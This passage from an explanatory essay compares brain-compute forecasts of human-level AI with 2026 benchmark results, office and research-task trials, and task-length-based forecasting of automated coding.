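A language model performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. (Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time.) Developers of the leading models don't disclose the number of active parameters, and outside guesses run from about 10^11 to a little over 10^12. Taking 10^12 and a speed of 50 tokens per second:

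running speed = 2 × 10^12 × 50 = 10^14 FLOP/s

This is a tenth of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain, though it excludes the extra compute needed to process long documents. At a person's reading speed of about five tokens a second, the model needs only 10^13 FLOP per subjective second, a thousandth of the 10^16 that Cotra assumed.

Such a model can't yet do everything a person can, so the figure is an upper limit only for the tasks it does perform. Even for those, the FLOP/s of a single copy can understate the computation used, because a developer may run a thousand copies on a hard problem, for a total of 10^17 FLOP/s, and let them work for much longer than a person would.

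### Proofs, puzzles and office work

AI systems now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has also helped solve long-open problems and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems.

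It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle environments, and used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. However, scores on this test depend on the set-up. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard set-up.

Results on ordinary work are less impressive. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of everyday computer programs, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 trial in which the group gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

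AI research itself shows the same unevenness. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company said it now had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

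Without that direction, the agents fail much more often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

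### Why "human-level" has no single date

To compare these systems with a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, a forecaster first has to choose a test. The systems already outperform nearly everyone on hard mathematics with checkable answers. But they fail about half the time on two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI, and Epoch AI would not yet hire one. A person's abilities are linked because they depend on the same brain, whereas developers can improve one ability of an AI system much faster than another, especially when a computer can check the answers during training.

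On the day the model came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said artificial general intelligence had arrived, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the research intern he had wanted, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. Both descriptions can be true, because "general intelligence" has no agreed threshold and an intern can have general abilities without being an expert.

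Cotra's standard, a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, is stricter than most, and AI had not met it by December 2026. That doesn't yet refute her forecast, which gave AI about an 8% chance of meeting the standard before 2030. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 could count as early, late or exactly right, depending on which human abilities the judges require.

### Task length in place of brain compute

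Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022, as Hadshar notes in the comparison with tournament forecasts. In 2023 Tom Davidson published the successor model that Crox later tested. It kept Cotra's framework, including a training requirement like hers, so the brain estimate still affects its dates. It also added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043.

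The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has largely dropped that requirement. It became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its forecasters track AI capabilities, using measures such as METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, and ask when AI could automate all the coding at a leading company. According to Alexander, they guessed that AI would need to handle tasks lasting a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development.

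The arithmetic is much simpler than Cotra's. Suppose that systems can reliably do tasks that take a person one working day, that the necessary length is one working month, or 20 days, and that task length doubles every six months:

doublings needed = log 20 ÷ log 2 = 4.3

time needed = 4.3 × 0.5 = 2.2 years

If the required task length is ten times greater, the date moves another 1.7 years later. An error in the target length matters fairly little because the length of tasks AI can do grows fast, just as an error in the brain estimate matters little when effective compute grows fast. An error in the doubling time matters more. Nobody knows whether a system that can do month-long test tasks could also do a month of real work.

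Forecasters can check this approach every few months, which is a big advantage over brain anchors. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Both forecasts still depend on compute, because the group expects progress to slow when growth in training compute and research staff slows, but they don't depend on how many FLOP/s a brain performs.
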